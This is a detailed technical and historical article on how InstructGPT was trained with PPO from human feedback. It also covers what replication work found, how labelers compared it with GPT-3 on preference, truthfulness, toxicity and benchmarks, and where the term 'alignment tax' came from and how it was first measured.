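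Sharing one reward model also made it easier to compare policies, since differences between them could not come from differences in the scoring. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. OpenAI needed that larger model to train the small one this way, but customers did not have to run it.

The reward model's starting point seems to have mattered little. Ouyang and colleagues began with a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, a choice they attributed to historical reasons. Starting from plain GPT-3 or a supervised InstructGPT model gave similar results.

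### One prompt, one answer, one score

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task. An episode of a video game may contain thousands of moves, each of which changes what happens next. In an InstructGPT episode, the policy answered one randomly drawn customer prompt. The episode ended once the reward model had scored the answer, which had no effect on the next prompt.

The reward model's score arrives only at the end, but the KL penalty applies at every token. For the token y_t, the reward is

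−β log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t) ), plus r(x, y) if y_t is the last token

Here π is the current policy and π_SFT is the frozen supervised model it started from. The coefficient β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty. A token that has become more probable since the start of training lowers the reward, and one that has become less probable raises it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the sum of these terms never raises the reward, because KL divergence cannot be negative.

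The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Suppose the answer that scored 1.2 has a total log ratio of 10. The penalty is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, which leaves a net reward of 1.0.

A log ratio of 10 means that the policy is now about 22,000 times as likely to write this answer as it was at the start. The change per token is modest. In an answer of 88 tokens, the average length of the labelers' answers to customers' prompts, each token has become about 1.12 times as probable on average. The penalty for this much drift is also small. A score advantage of 0.2 is enough to offset it, which corresponds to a predicted 55 percent chance that people prefer the answer.

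### Which tokens get the credit

An answer could run to 1,000 tokens, and a single score at the end does not show which of them made it good. PPO estimates each token's contribution with the value function, a network that takes the prompt and the answer so far as input and predicts the remaining reward, after penalties. Training repeatedly corrects these predictions against the actual rewards.

Suppose the value function predicts 0.6 when it has seen only the prompt. The answer ends with a net reward of 1.0, so it did 0.4 better than expected. Now suppose that most of the improvement came at one token, perhaps the point where the answer turned to the question the user meant to ask. The prediction rose from 0.6 to 0.9 there, and the token's KL penalty was 0.01. The surprise at that token is

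δ_t = (reward at t) + V(after t) − V(before t) = −0.01 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.29

where V is the value function's prediction. Over the whole answer, the surprises add up to 0.4.

A token's advantage measures how much better things went after it than the value function expected. The usual formula adds the surprises that came later, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

If λ is 0, each token gets credit only for its own surprise, which works badly when the value function's predictions are poor, while a λ of 1 gives each token credit for everything that followed, including much that was due to chance. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default. At that setting, a surprise 50 tokens later counts for 8 percent of its full weight, so the score at the end of a long answer has almost no direct effect on the opening words. The score affects those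 words mainly through the value function, whose predictions have to start rising early in answers that will end well.

Subtracting the value function's prediction also corrects for the fact that scores for different prompts are not comparable. If the reward model gives high scores to every answer to a certain prompt, the value function learns to predict high scores for that prompt, and an ordinary answer gets no credit.

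### The clip

Training makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so. The estimates are noisy, however, and they describe the policy as it was when it wrote the answers. A large update could ruin the policy on the strength of a few lucky samples. PPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was written:

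ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

and maximizes, on average over tokens,

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, training raises its probability until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that point the expression is flat, and the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for example when updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.07. The clip does not apply in that case, so training pushes the probability back up at full strength.

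The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip does so relative to the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty always uses the supervised model as its reference. Because the clip's reference changes with every batch, the small changes it permits can add up to a large one.

### The full objective

Putting the reward, the penalty and ordinary pretraining together, Ouyang and colleagues maximized

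objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_φ(z) ]

E denotes an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The policy's parameters are φ. The value function, the advantages and the clip do not appear because they belong to the method for maximizing the first average. OpenAI called the version with γ = 0 "PPO" and the full version "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

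Only the reward pulls the policy towards answers that people prefer. The KL penalty is smallest when the policy does not change, and the pretraining term pulls the policy back towards predicting web text.

When Ouyang and colleagues removed the KL penalty by setting β to 0 and kept the pretraining term, labelers rated the answers poorly. Ratings were also poor with β set to 2. At that setting, the log ratio of 10 in the example would subtract 20 points instead of 0.2, which no realistic gain in score could offset. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02.

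That optimum is surprisingly low. In theory, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply an answer's probability relative to another's by e^50, a number with 22 digits. A real training run presumably stops far short of this. If so, the learning rate and the length of training also limited how far the policy moved, and the best value of β would not carry over to a much longer run.

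Labelers liked the answers about as much with the pretraining term as without it. OpenAI had added the term to recover scores on public tests that had dropped during PPO training. It also made training the two smaller policies less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of those policies with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### The settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
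| Starting policy | Supervised model, two epochs, 10 percent pretraining text |
| Episodes | 256,000 |
| Batch size | 512 answers, so 500 iterations |
| Minibatch size | 64 answers, so eight updates per iteration |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 |
| Pretraining coefficient γ | 27.8 |
| Pretraining examples | Eight per episode |
| Clip | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 (the policy's probabilities, unaltered) |
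| Reward model and value function | 6 billion parameters each |

The 256,000 episodes drew on about 31,000 prompts, so the policy generated about eight separate answers to each prompt. Doubling the number of episodes did not help the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues left open whether larger models or a wider range of prompts would change that.

They chose several of these values by having people rate the results. A batch size of 512 did best of the five tried between 64 and 1,024. Minibatches of 32 were slightly better than 64, but 64 made fuller use of the hardware. Eight pretraining examples per episode was a compromise that doubled the training time compared with using none. With four, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With 32, early results looked better, but training took several times as long.

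Tuning was much thinner for the largest model, where the cost allowed only two learning rates. Even so, the final training run for the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6 percent of what OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3 and 12 times what the supervised stage had taken. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

### What replication turned up

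A reader could follow all these formulas and settings and still get a model that rambles or writes gibberish. Huang and colleagues reproduced the summarization work because InstructGPT's general tasks are hard to evaluate and slow to train on. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, repeated each run with four random seeds, and listed more than 20 implementation details. Their evidence comes from a single task, judged by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, rather than by people.

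The reward model is trained only on its score at the special token that marks the end of a text, so its outputs elsewhere are meaningless. In one example, the outputs along a summary were nearly all negative, as low as −7.04, but the score at the end token was 0.65. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which taught the policy to finish within the limit, and they believe OpenAI did the same. Lambert also recommends this approach, because answers that are cut off otherwise get unpredictable scores.

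A related mistake is easy to make in the supervised stage. Training programs pad short examples to a common length, and many use the end token as padding. The program then leaves every end token out of the loss, including the real one that marks the end of the example. A model trained this way never learns to stop and often keeps writing summary after summary.

OpenAI had used dropout in the 16-epoch supervised models, but it causes problems in PPO because it randomly makes the same model give the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratio ρ_t should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch, since the policy has not yet changed, but with dropout it differs from 1. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues switched it off in all three stages.

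Lambert writes that the value function's starting point can have a large impact on performance, and credits InstructGPT with establishing the standard choice, which is to start from a copy of the reward model. Other developers have instead added a new output layer to the supervised model. A few have reset all of the network's weights, which makes PPO training take longer.

Another common step is whitening, which rescales a batch of numbers to have a standard deviation of 1. PPO implementations routinely whiten the advantages, also shifting their average to 0. When Huang and colleagues rescaled the rewards as well, the summaries became shorter and won fewer comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the rescaling had mainly changed the length. PPO's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, in contrast, held at every length.

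With all this in place, GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. But two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters failed. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, compared with 14 and 18 for Stiennon and colleagues' final models, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. The policy had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet the failed runs scored higher than the other two on the training objective, which already includes the KL penalty. All four runs used a penalty coefficient of 0.05, more than twice InstructGPT's, and differed only in their random seed.

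A weak reward model may be part of the explanation. The 1-billion-parameter reward model predicted 63 percent of human choices, compared with 69 percent for the largest one, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, worse than chance. If so, OpenAI's decision to train its smallest policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model helped performance as well as being convenient.

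The clip, which gives PPO much of its reputation for stability, can be unnecessary. Lambert notes that if PPO makes only one update per batch, the policy has not changed when the update is computed, so every ratio is 1 and the clip never takes effect. PPO is then close to a much simpler, older method. InstructGPT made eight updates per batch. It used each answer only once, but the policy had already changed seven times by the last minibatch, so the clip could still take effect.

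The formulas above don't specify how to average over tokens. If a program averages within each answer first, each token gets a weight of 1/4 in a four-token answer and 1/7 in a seven-token answer, so training penalizes each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch removes this difference but gives long answers more influence overall. Lambert thinks that the best choice depends on the setup, and that for RLHF people often pick whichever makes training most stable.

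Large training systems now have a problem similar to the one dropout caused. They generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters. The ratio may then differ from 1 before any update. The usual correction is to weight each token's update by its probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generating program, with the weight capped, often at 2. Lambert reports that most major open-source training libraries have adopted this correction, and that it matters most for very long answers, where small differences build up over thousands of tokens.

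## March 2022: what the preference for the smaller model showed

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Its best-known result is that labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. The comparison was indirect, and it reflects how easily people could get a useful answer from each model more than what each model could do.

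### How labelers compared the models

The test used 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Half of the prompts had 49 tokens or fewer. At each of three sizes, Ouyang and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-3: the base model, the base model with a helpful prefix, the supervised model, the PPO model and PPO-ptx. Labelers gave each answer an overall score from one to seven and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained invented facts. Their rule of thumb for borderline cases was to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

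The prefix was a few-shot prompt placed before the customer's request, so that GPT-3 would continue the pattern by answering. Two members of the team, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, competed to find a good one. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes. One of Almeida's won because it led to the highest reward-model scores on the validation prompts.

Labelers ranked base GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the supervised fine-tuned models, with the PPO models highest. In direct comparisons between models of 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3 percent of cases, and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71 ± 4 percent.

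Those two percentages show how much of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people prompted it. A preference of 85 percent means odds of 5.7 to 1 against GPT-3, and 71 percent means odds of 2.4 to 1. An hour of one person's prompt writing therefore cut those odds by more than half, without further training the model.

Some of the remaining preference may be for longer answers. In OpenAI's summarization work, length had explained about a third of the gap between models trained on feedback and supervised ones. Ouyang and colleagues reported no correction for length, although they instructed labelers to mark down rambling.

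### The small model against the large one

Ouyang and colleagues scored each of the fifteen models by how often labelers preferred its answers to those of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, because there were too many possible pairs (105) to compare directly. They chose that baseline because it ranked near the middle. A baseline that nearly always won would have made it hard to distinguish the other models.

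The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT won more of these comparisons than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. This result is the basis for the famous claim that labelers preferred the smaller model. Ouyang and colleagues gave head-to-head percentages only for pairs of 175-billion-parameter models, so there is no published figure for how often labelers preferred the small InstructGPT's answer to the large GPT-3's.

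A model that does better than another against a common baseline will not necessarily be preferred in a direct comparison. The paper has enough data to check how well the first result predicts the second. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT both directly and through the supervised baseline. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4 percent of the time, or odds of 2.76 to 1. They preferred the FLAN model to the baseline 29.8 percent of the time, or odds of 0.42 to 1. Under the model of paired comparisons that OpenAI used for its reward models, dividing the first odds by the second predicts the odds in a direct comparison, which come to 6.5 to 1, or an 87 percent preference for InstructGPT. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred InstructGPT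 78 percent of the time. For T0, the prediction is 88 percent and the measured figure was 79 percent.

Comparing two models' scores against a common opponent gave the right winner both times but overstated the margin by about nine points. The small InstructGPT therefore probably did beat the large GPT-3, but the margin is unknown and may be smaller than the gap between their scores.

### Other labelers and other prompts

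The labelers who judged the final models had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only their personal tastes. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues had a separate group of labelers judge the same models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

The prompts in the main test put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a pattern for the model to continue. One gives an ungrammatical sentence and its correction, then a second ungrammatical sentence. Another is the opening of a story. Such prompts should suit GPT-3, and the researchers left out the prefix because customers had already worded the prompts to get GPT-3 to do the task. The results hardly changed, except that PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The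 preference for InstructGPT therefore did not depend on using prompts that put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

### Truthfulness

Some prompts, such as a request to summarize a supplied article, call for an answer that uses only information in the prompt. Labelers found invented facts in 41 percent of GPT-3's answers to these prompts and 21 percent of InstructGPT's. These prompts made up about 12 percent of the test prompts, and the researchers pooled the three model sizes to have enough data.

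In the chart that accompanied its January announcement, OpenAI put the rate of invented facts at 41 percent for GPT-3, 17 percent for InstructGPT and 8 percent for models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning thus undid part of the supervised stage's improvement. One possible reason is that labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for the reward model. Another is that the labelers' own answers, which the supervised models imitated, were short, and short answers leave less room for invention. Labelers still preferred the PPO models overall, even though the final instructions put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks.

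TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, using 817 questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Answers should be informative as well as true, since a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. A language model trained as an automatic judge rated 25 percent of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers and 69 percent of InstructGPT's as both true and informative.

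Human raters of the same kind of answers found a gain that Ouyang and colleagues called small but significant. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, had pointed out to them that the automatic scores made the improvement look larger than it was. Ouyang and colleagues still wrote in the introduction to the March paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they wrote only "more often".

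One exception in the human ratings was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers preferred this model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so their preference cannot have come from a general improvement in truthfulness.

Even the largest InstructGPT could accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts" believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and added several other theories before stating that no hard evidence supports them. GPT-3's answer, which described socks that taste of enlightenment, was no better. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises.

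### Toxicity and bias

The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them offensive, for a model to complete. They scored the completions with an automatic service and had labelers rate completions of 1,729 prompts by three 175-billion-parameter models. When the prompt included an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. The average automatic score was 0.231 for the largest GPT-3 and 0.234 for the largest InstructGPT, where lower is less toxic.

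The researchers also gave both models the opposite instruction, to use maximally biased and offensive language. GPT-3's score rose to 0.285 and InstructGPT's to 0.400. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive, but had changed its default behavior little. On customers' prompts, OpenAI found no significant change in how often answers were sexual or violent or denigrated a protected group. Such answers were rare from both models.

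The supervised model was the least toxic of the three that labelers rated, but it also wrote the least natural continuations and came last in their rankings. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be producing very short or broken text, in which case its low toxicity would be weak evidence that it had learned to avoid toxic language.

The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and calculated the probability the model gave each version. The entropy of the choice is 1 bit, the maximum, when the two are equally probable, and close to 0 when the model strongly favors one. Training barely changed the average entropy. On Winogender, a set of 120 pairs about gender and occupation, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, the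 averages were 0.410 and 0.413.

With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696 on Winogender and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, well below GPT-3's 0.796 and 0.362. By this measure, the instruction made InstructGPT more biased. But entropy reflects only how strongly a model prefers one sentence over another, so a model that strongly prefers the stereotypical sentence gets the same score as one that prefers the alternative just as strongly. Ouyang and colleagues found that the instructed models were more certain of their choices whether or not the choices were stereotypical.

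### Preference is not capability

Scale AI published Andresen's write-up of a 2022 talk by Long Ouyang, which presents the result under the heading "Invest in human feedback rather than bigger models". Scale AI had an interest in that conclusion because it had supplied some of the labelers. The conclusion is also a natural reading of the headline comparison. If people prefer a tuned model to an untuned one more than a hundred times its size, good feedback seems to improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in parameters would.

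Ouyang and colleagues provide evidence to test this in the same paper, where they also ran their models on public benchmarks that measure particular skills. The table gives few-shot scores for the two models in the main comparison, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Task | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a short scene | 55.9 | 79.1 |
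| SQuADv2 | Answer from a passage, or recognize that it holds no answer | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require comparing or calculating with figures in a passage | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of linked questions about a passage | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate from French into English | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| WSC | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| RTE | Decide whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 54.5 | 61.4 |
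| SST | Tell positive snippets from negative ones | 83.8 | 94.4 |

The large GPT-3 scored higher than the small InstructGPT on all eight, usually by a wide margin. On RTE, where guessing gives 50%, the small InstructGPT was barely above chance. On HellaSwag, SQuADv2 and DROP, it scored within two points of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. It did better than the large GPT-3 on summaries, scoring 0.214 to 0.196 on a version of ROUGE, which measures word overlap.

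The large GPT-3 also scored higher than the small InstructGPT in all eight zero-shot comparisons. On DROP, for instance, it scored 27.5 and the small InstructGPT 14.7. Its lead therefore didn't depend on few-shot prompts, which might favor GPT-3 because their worked examples serve the same purpose as InstructGPT's tuning.

These results are consistent with the labelers' preferences because the two kinds of test present the task differently. A benchmark prompt contains a passage, a question and the word "Answer:", so even a model that only continues text will usually produce an answer, and the score depends on whether the answer is right. A customer's request often leaves the format open. GPT-3 could fail such a request by continuing it instead of answering, even when it had the skill to answer. When one prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, the largest GPT-3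 supplied the missing baking instructions but no list. The largest InstructGPT began with the same baking instructions but then wrote the list.

In another example, the prompt contained a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. In the published sample, GPT-3 turned this into a multiple-choice question with four options, though Ouyang and colleagues report that it does answer the question about half the time. InstructGPT answered more reliably, but its published answer was not quite correct.

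OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts. It reasoned that the training had little opportunity to teach new skills because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. InstructGPT's behavior outside its training data supports this view. The data was almost entirely in English, yet the largest model could write a story in French about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, while GPT-3 responded to the same request with three more story prompts in French. An equivalent request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how common it was. Ouyang guessed in his talk that the behavior came from the wide variety of customers' requests.

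The human evaluation was also poorly suited to revealing gaps in a small model's knowledge. Most customers wanted writing or brainstorming, and a fluent advertisement or a list of ideas needs little specialist knowledge. Labelers also skipped requests they lacked the expertise to judge, which would have removed some of those where a larger model's knowledge matters most.

Estimates of how much InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 depend heavily on the measure. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures improvements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to give the same benefit. For InstructGPT's combined training, judged by human preference, the estimate is more than 3,900. That is far beyond the range of the InstructGPT experiment, in which the largest GPT-3 had used only about 135 times as much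 pretraining compute as the smallest. On other language tasks, the paper reports "little or no improvement" from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues made a more limited claim than Scale AI's heading did, about the compute that training required. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the final 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 and training the PPO-ptx model took 60, which together is 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute.

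The percentage is low partly because GPT-3 was so large. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version would have needed about 27 petaflop/s-days. The PPO-ptx run for the largest model used enough compute to pretrain that version twice.

These figures leave out people's time and the experiments that preceded the final runs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the total, including data collection and experimental runs, was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they did not publish that fraction or how much they spent on labelers. They stated in the NeurIPS checklist that they had not released the code and data needed to reproduce the main results, so outsiders could not estimate the cost by repeating the work.

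"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concluded that, for the time being, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, based on the low cost of alignment and the labelers' preferences. The March version limited this conclusion with the words "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution", which the NeurIPS version dropped.

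The better model depended on the task. For a company that wanted product descriptions from a one-line request, the small InstructGPT was probably the better choice, and it was much cheaper to run. A company that needed figures worked out from long passages would have done better with the large GPT-3 and a few worked examples. The claim also applies only once the models exist. Tuning made the abilities GPT-3 had gained in pretraining easier to use, so it cannot show that the pretraining was unnecessary.

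### Same size, different examples

The comparison with FLAN and T0 supports a conclusion about training data rather than model size, because every model in it had 175 billion parameters.

FLAN and T0, both from 2021, combined many public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, with a plain-language instruction added to each. Fine-tuning on these collections was known to help models with academic tasks they had not trained on. If any large collection of instructions with correct answers was enough, OpenAI had not needed to hire labelers.

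Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0 separately. FLAN had about 1.2 million examples and their copy of T0 had 96 million, so they sampled about a million from T0 to keep the amounts comparable. During training, they used their own reward model to score the model's answers to customers' prompts, and kept the version that scored highest. For both collections, that version had been trained on 896,000 examples. With FLAN, the scores had stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

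Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 with the prefix. Fine-tuning on nearly 900,000 examples had therefore helped about as much as the prefix, which Almeida spent an hour writing. Both models did worse than the supervised baseline, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues called the difference slight in their introduction, but FLAN won only 29.8 percent of comparisons with the baseline and T0 won 26.8 percent, so labelers preferred the baseline more than twice as often.

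The supervised baseline is the right model to compare with the FLAN and T0 models on the effect of training examples, because InstructGPT also learned from rankings. The baseline had about one seventieth as many examples as the FLAN and T0 models. It went through them 16 times, but even counting every repetition, it processed fewer than a quarter as many.

OpenAI's examples were better for this purpose, but the experiment does not isolate why. Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. Public datasets mostly cover tasks that a computer can score, which were only a small part of what customers wanted. It is also hard to make these datasets as varied as real users' requests. Both explanations concern how well the training tasks matched the test, not how well the answers were written. To test answer quality separately, the researchers would have needed two sets of answers to the same prompts,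 one careful and one careless.

The test also favored OpenAI's data. The supervised baseline was trained on some customer prompts and on prompts that labelers wrote based on customers' plans. It was then tested on more customer prompts, and the judges came from the team that had written its training examples. Using the reward model to select the FLAN and T0 versions helped those models instead, because it picked the versions most likely to please the judges.

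Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a model meant to follow the broadest range of instructions should train on both academic tasks and prompts from API users. They did not report how the FLAN and T0 models scored on the public benchmarks, where those models could easily have outperformed InstructGPT.

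## 2022: the alignment tax, defined and first measured

The public benchmarks also show that alignment training lowered some of GPT-3's scores. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax", a term researchers had first used for something much broader than lower test scores.

### From years of work to points on a test

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) One project takes every shortcut and builds a superintelligence without aligning it. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent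 longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

The argument is mostly an analogy to ordinary engineering. NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Engineers can't tell beforehand which part will fail, so they have to strengthen every part. An AI project that took similar care would need tools for inspecting the system, longer tests, and people to approve the system's major actions, and waiting for their approval would slow everything down. Yudkowsky had only analogies to support the figure of 50 percent, and ended by asking what he was missing. The page is now on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and does not use the word "tax".

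Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on robots and Atari games. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), distinguishes an AI system that is trying to do what people want from one that is good at doing it. Competence may improve with time, but alignment is a separate problem. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that the tax in Christiano's scheme covers only the extra technical cost of alignment.

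An alignment tax can be developers' time, computing or lost performance. The Alignment Forum describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, so developers can only deploy an unaligned system or none. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page gives Christiano's two ways of handling the cases in between. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by finding ways to align the methods developers already use with little extra work, computing or loss of performance.

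Researchers differed in how much priority they gave the second approach. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cared more about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

The narrower meaning appeared in December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* of a tax on performance that might leave aligned models weaker than raw ones. They worked at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded that year. Anyone who has both versions of a model can easily measure this kind of tax by giving them the same test. But the narrower meaning leaves out most of what Yudkowsky had in mind. In the broad sense, InstructGPT's tax also includes the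 labelers' pay, the researchers' time and about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing.

### Why a tax matters

If alignment makes a model worse at tasks customers care about, a company that skips it has a better product to sell, and its competitors come under pressure to skip it too. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting a procedure without an alignment tax, and warned that a technique with a high tax might never be adopted.

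The incentive to skip alignment depends on who benefits from it. InstructGPT was trained to be helpful to the user, which customers want anyway, so a company that needed product descriptions would have chosen it even if the training had made its French much worse. The incentive is stronger when alignment benefits someone else, as when a model refuses to help with a theft. OpenAI had put off training for refusals, so the InstructGPT experiments measured the tax on the kind of alignment that was easiest to sell.

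### What GPT-3 lost

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on the eight tests used for the small InstructGPT in the earlier comparison, plus the zero-shot version of DROP. "SFT" is the supervised model, "PPO" is the version without pretraining text, and "PPO-ptx" is InstructGPT. The tax is GPT-3's score minus the tuned model's, rounded to the nearest point, so a negative tax is a gain. All rows are few-shot except the one marked zero-shot.

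| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | SFT tax | PPO tax | PPO-ptx tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | −1 | 7 | 2 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 | −3 | 9 | −2 |
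| WSC | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 | −9 | −10 | −15 |
| SST | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without pretraining text, the tax was severe. PPO lowered GPT-3's score by a quarter on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, and by a third in translation. On both tests, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model did worse than an untuned GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, about 1/135 as many, which scored 58.9 on SQuADv2 and 31.4 in translation.

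Adding pretraining text to PPO, a variant called PPO-ptx, removed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues reported "minimal performance regressions". A rough average of the eight few-shot scores falls from 63.1 for GPT-3 to 56.1 with PPO, then rises to 64.8 with PPO-ptx. But the whole gain over GPT-3 comes from RTE, which has only 277 questions. On the other seven tests, PPO-ptx averages 0.3 points below GPT-3.

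An average near zero also hides losses and gains that matter to different people. Someone who uses the model to translate still loses 3 points and gains nothing from better scores on HellaSwag. Some of the small differences mean little, since WSC has 104 questions and a tax of 1 point there is a single question. SQuADv2, HellaSwag and DROP each have around 10,000 questions, so their results are much less likely to be due to chance.

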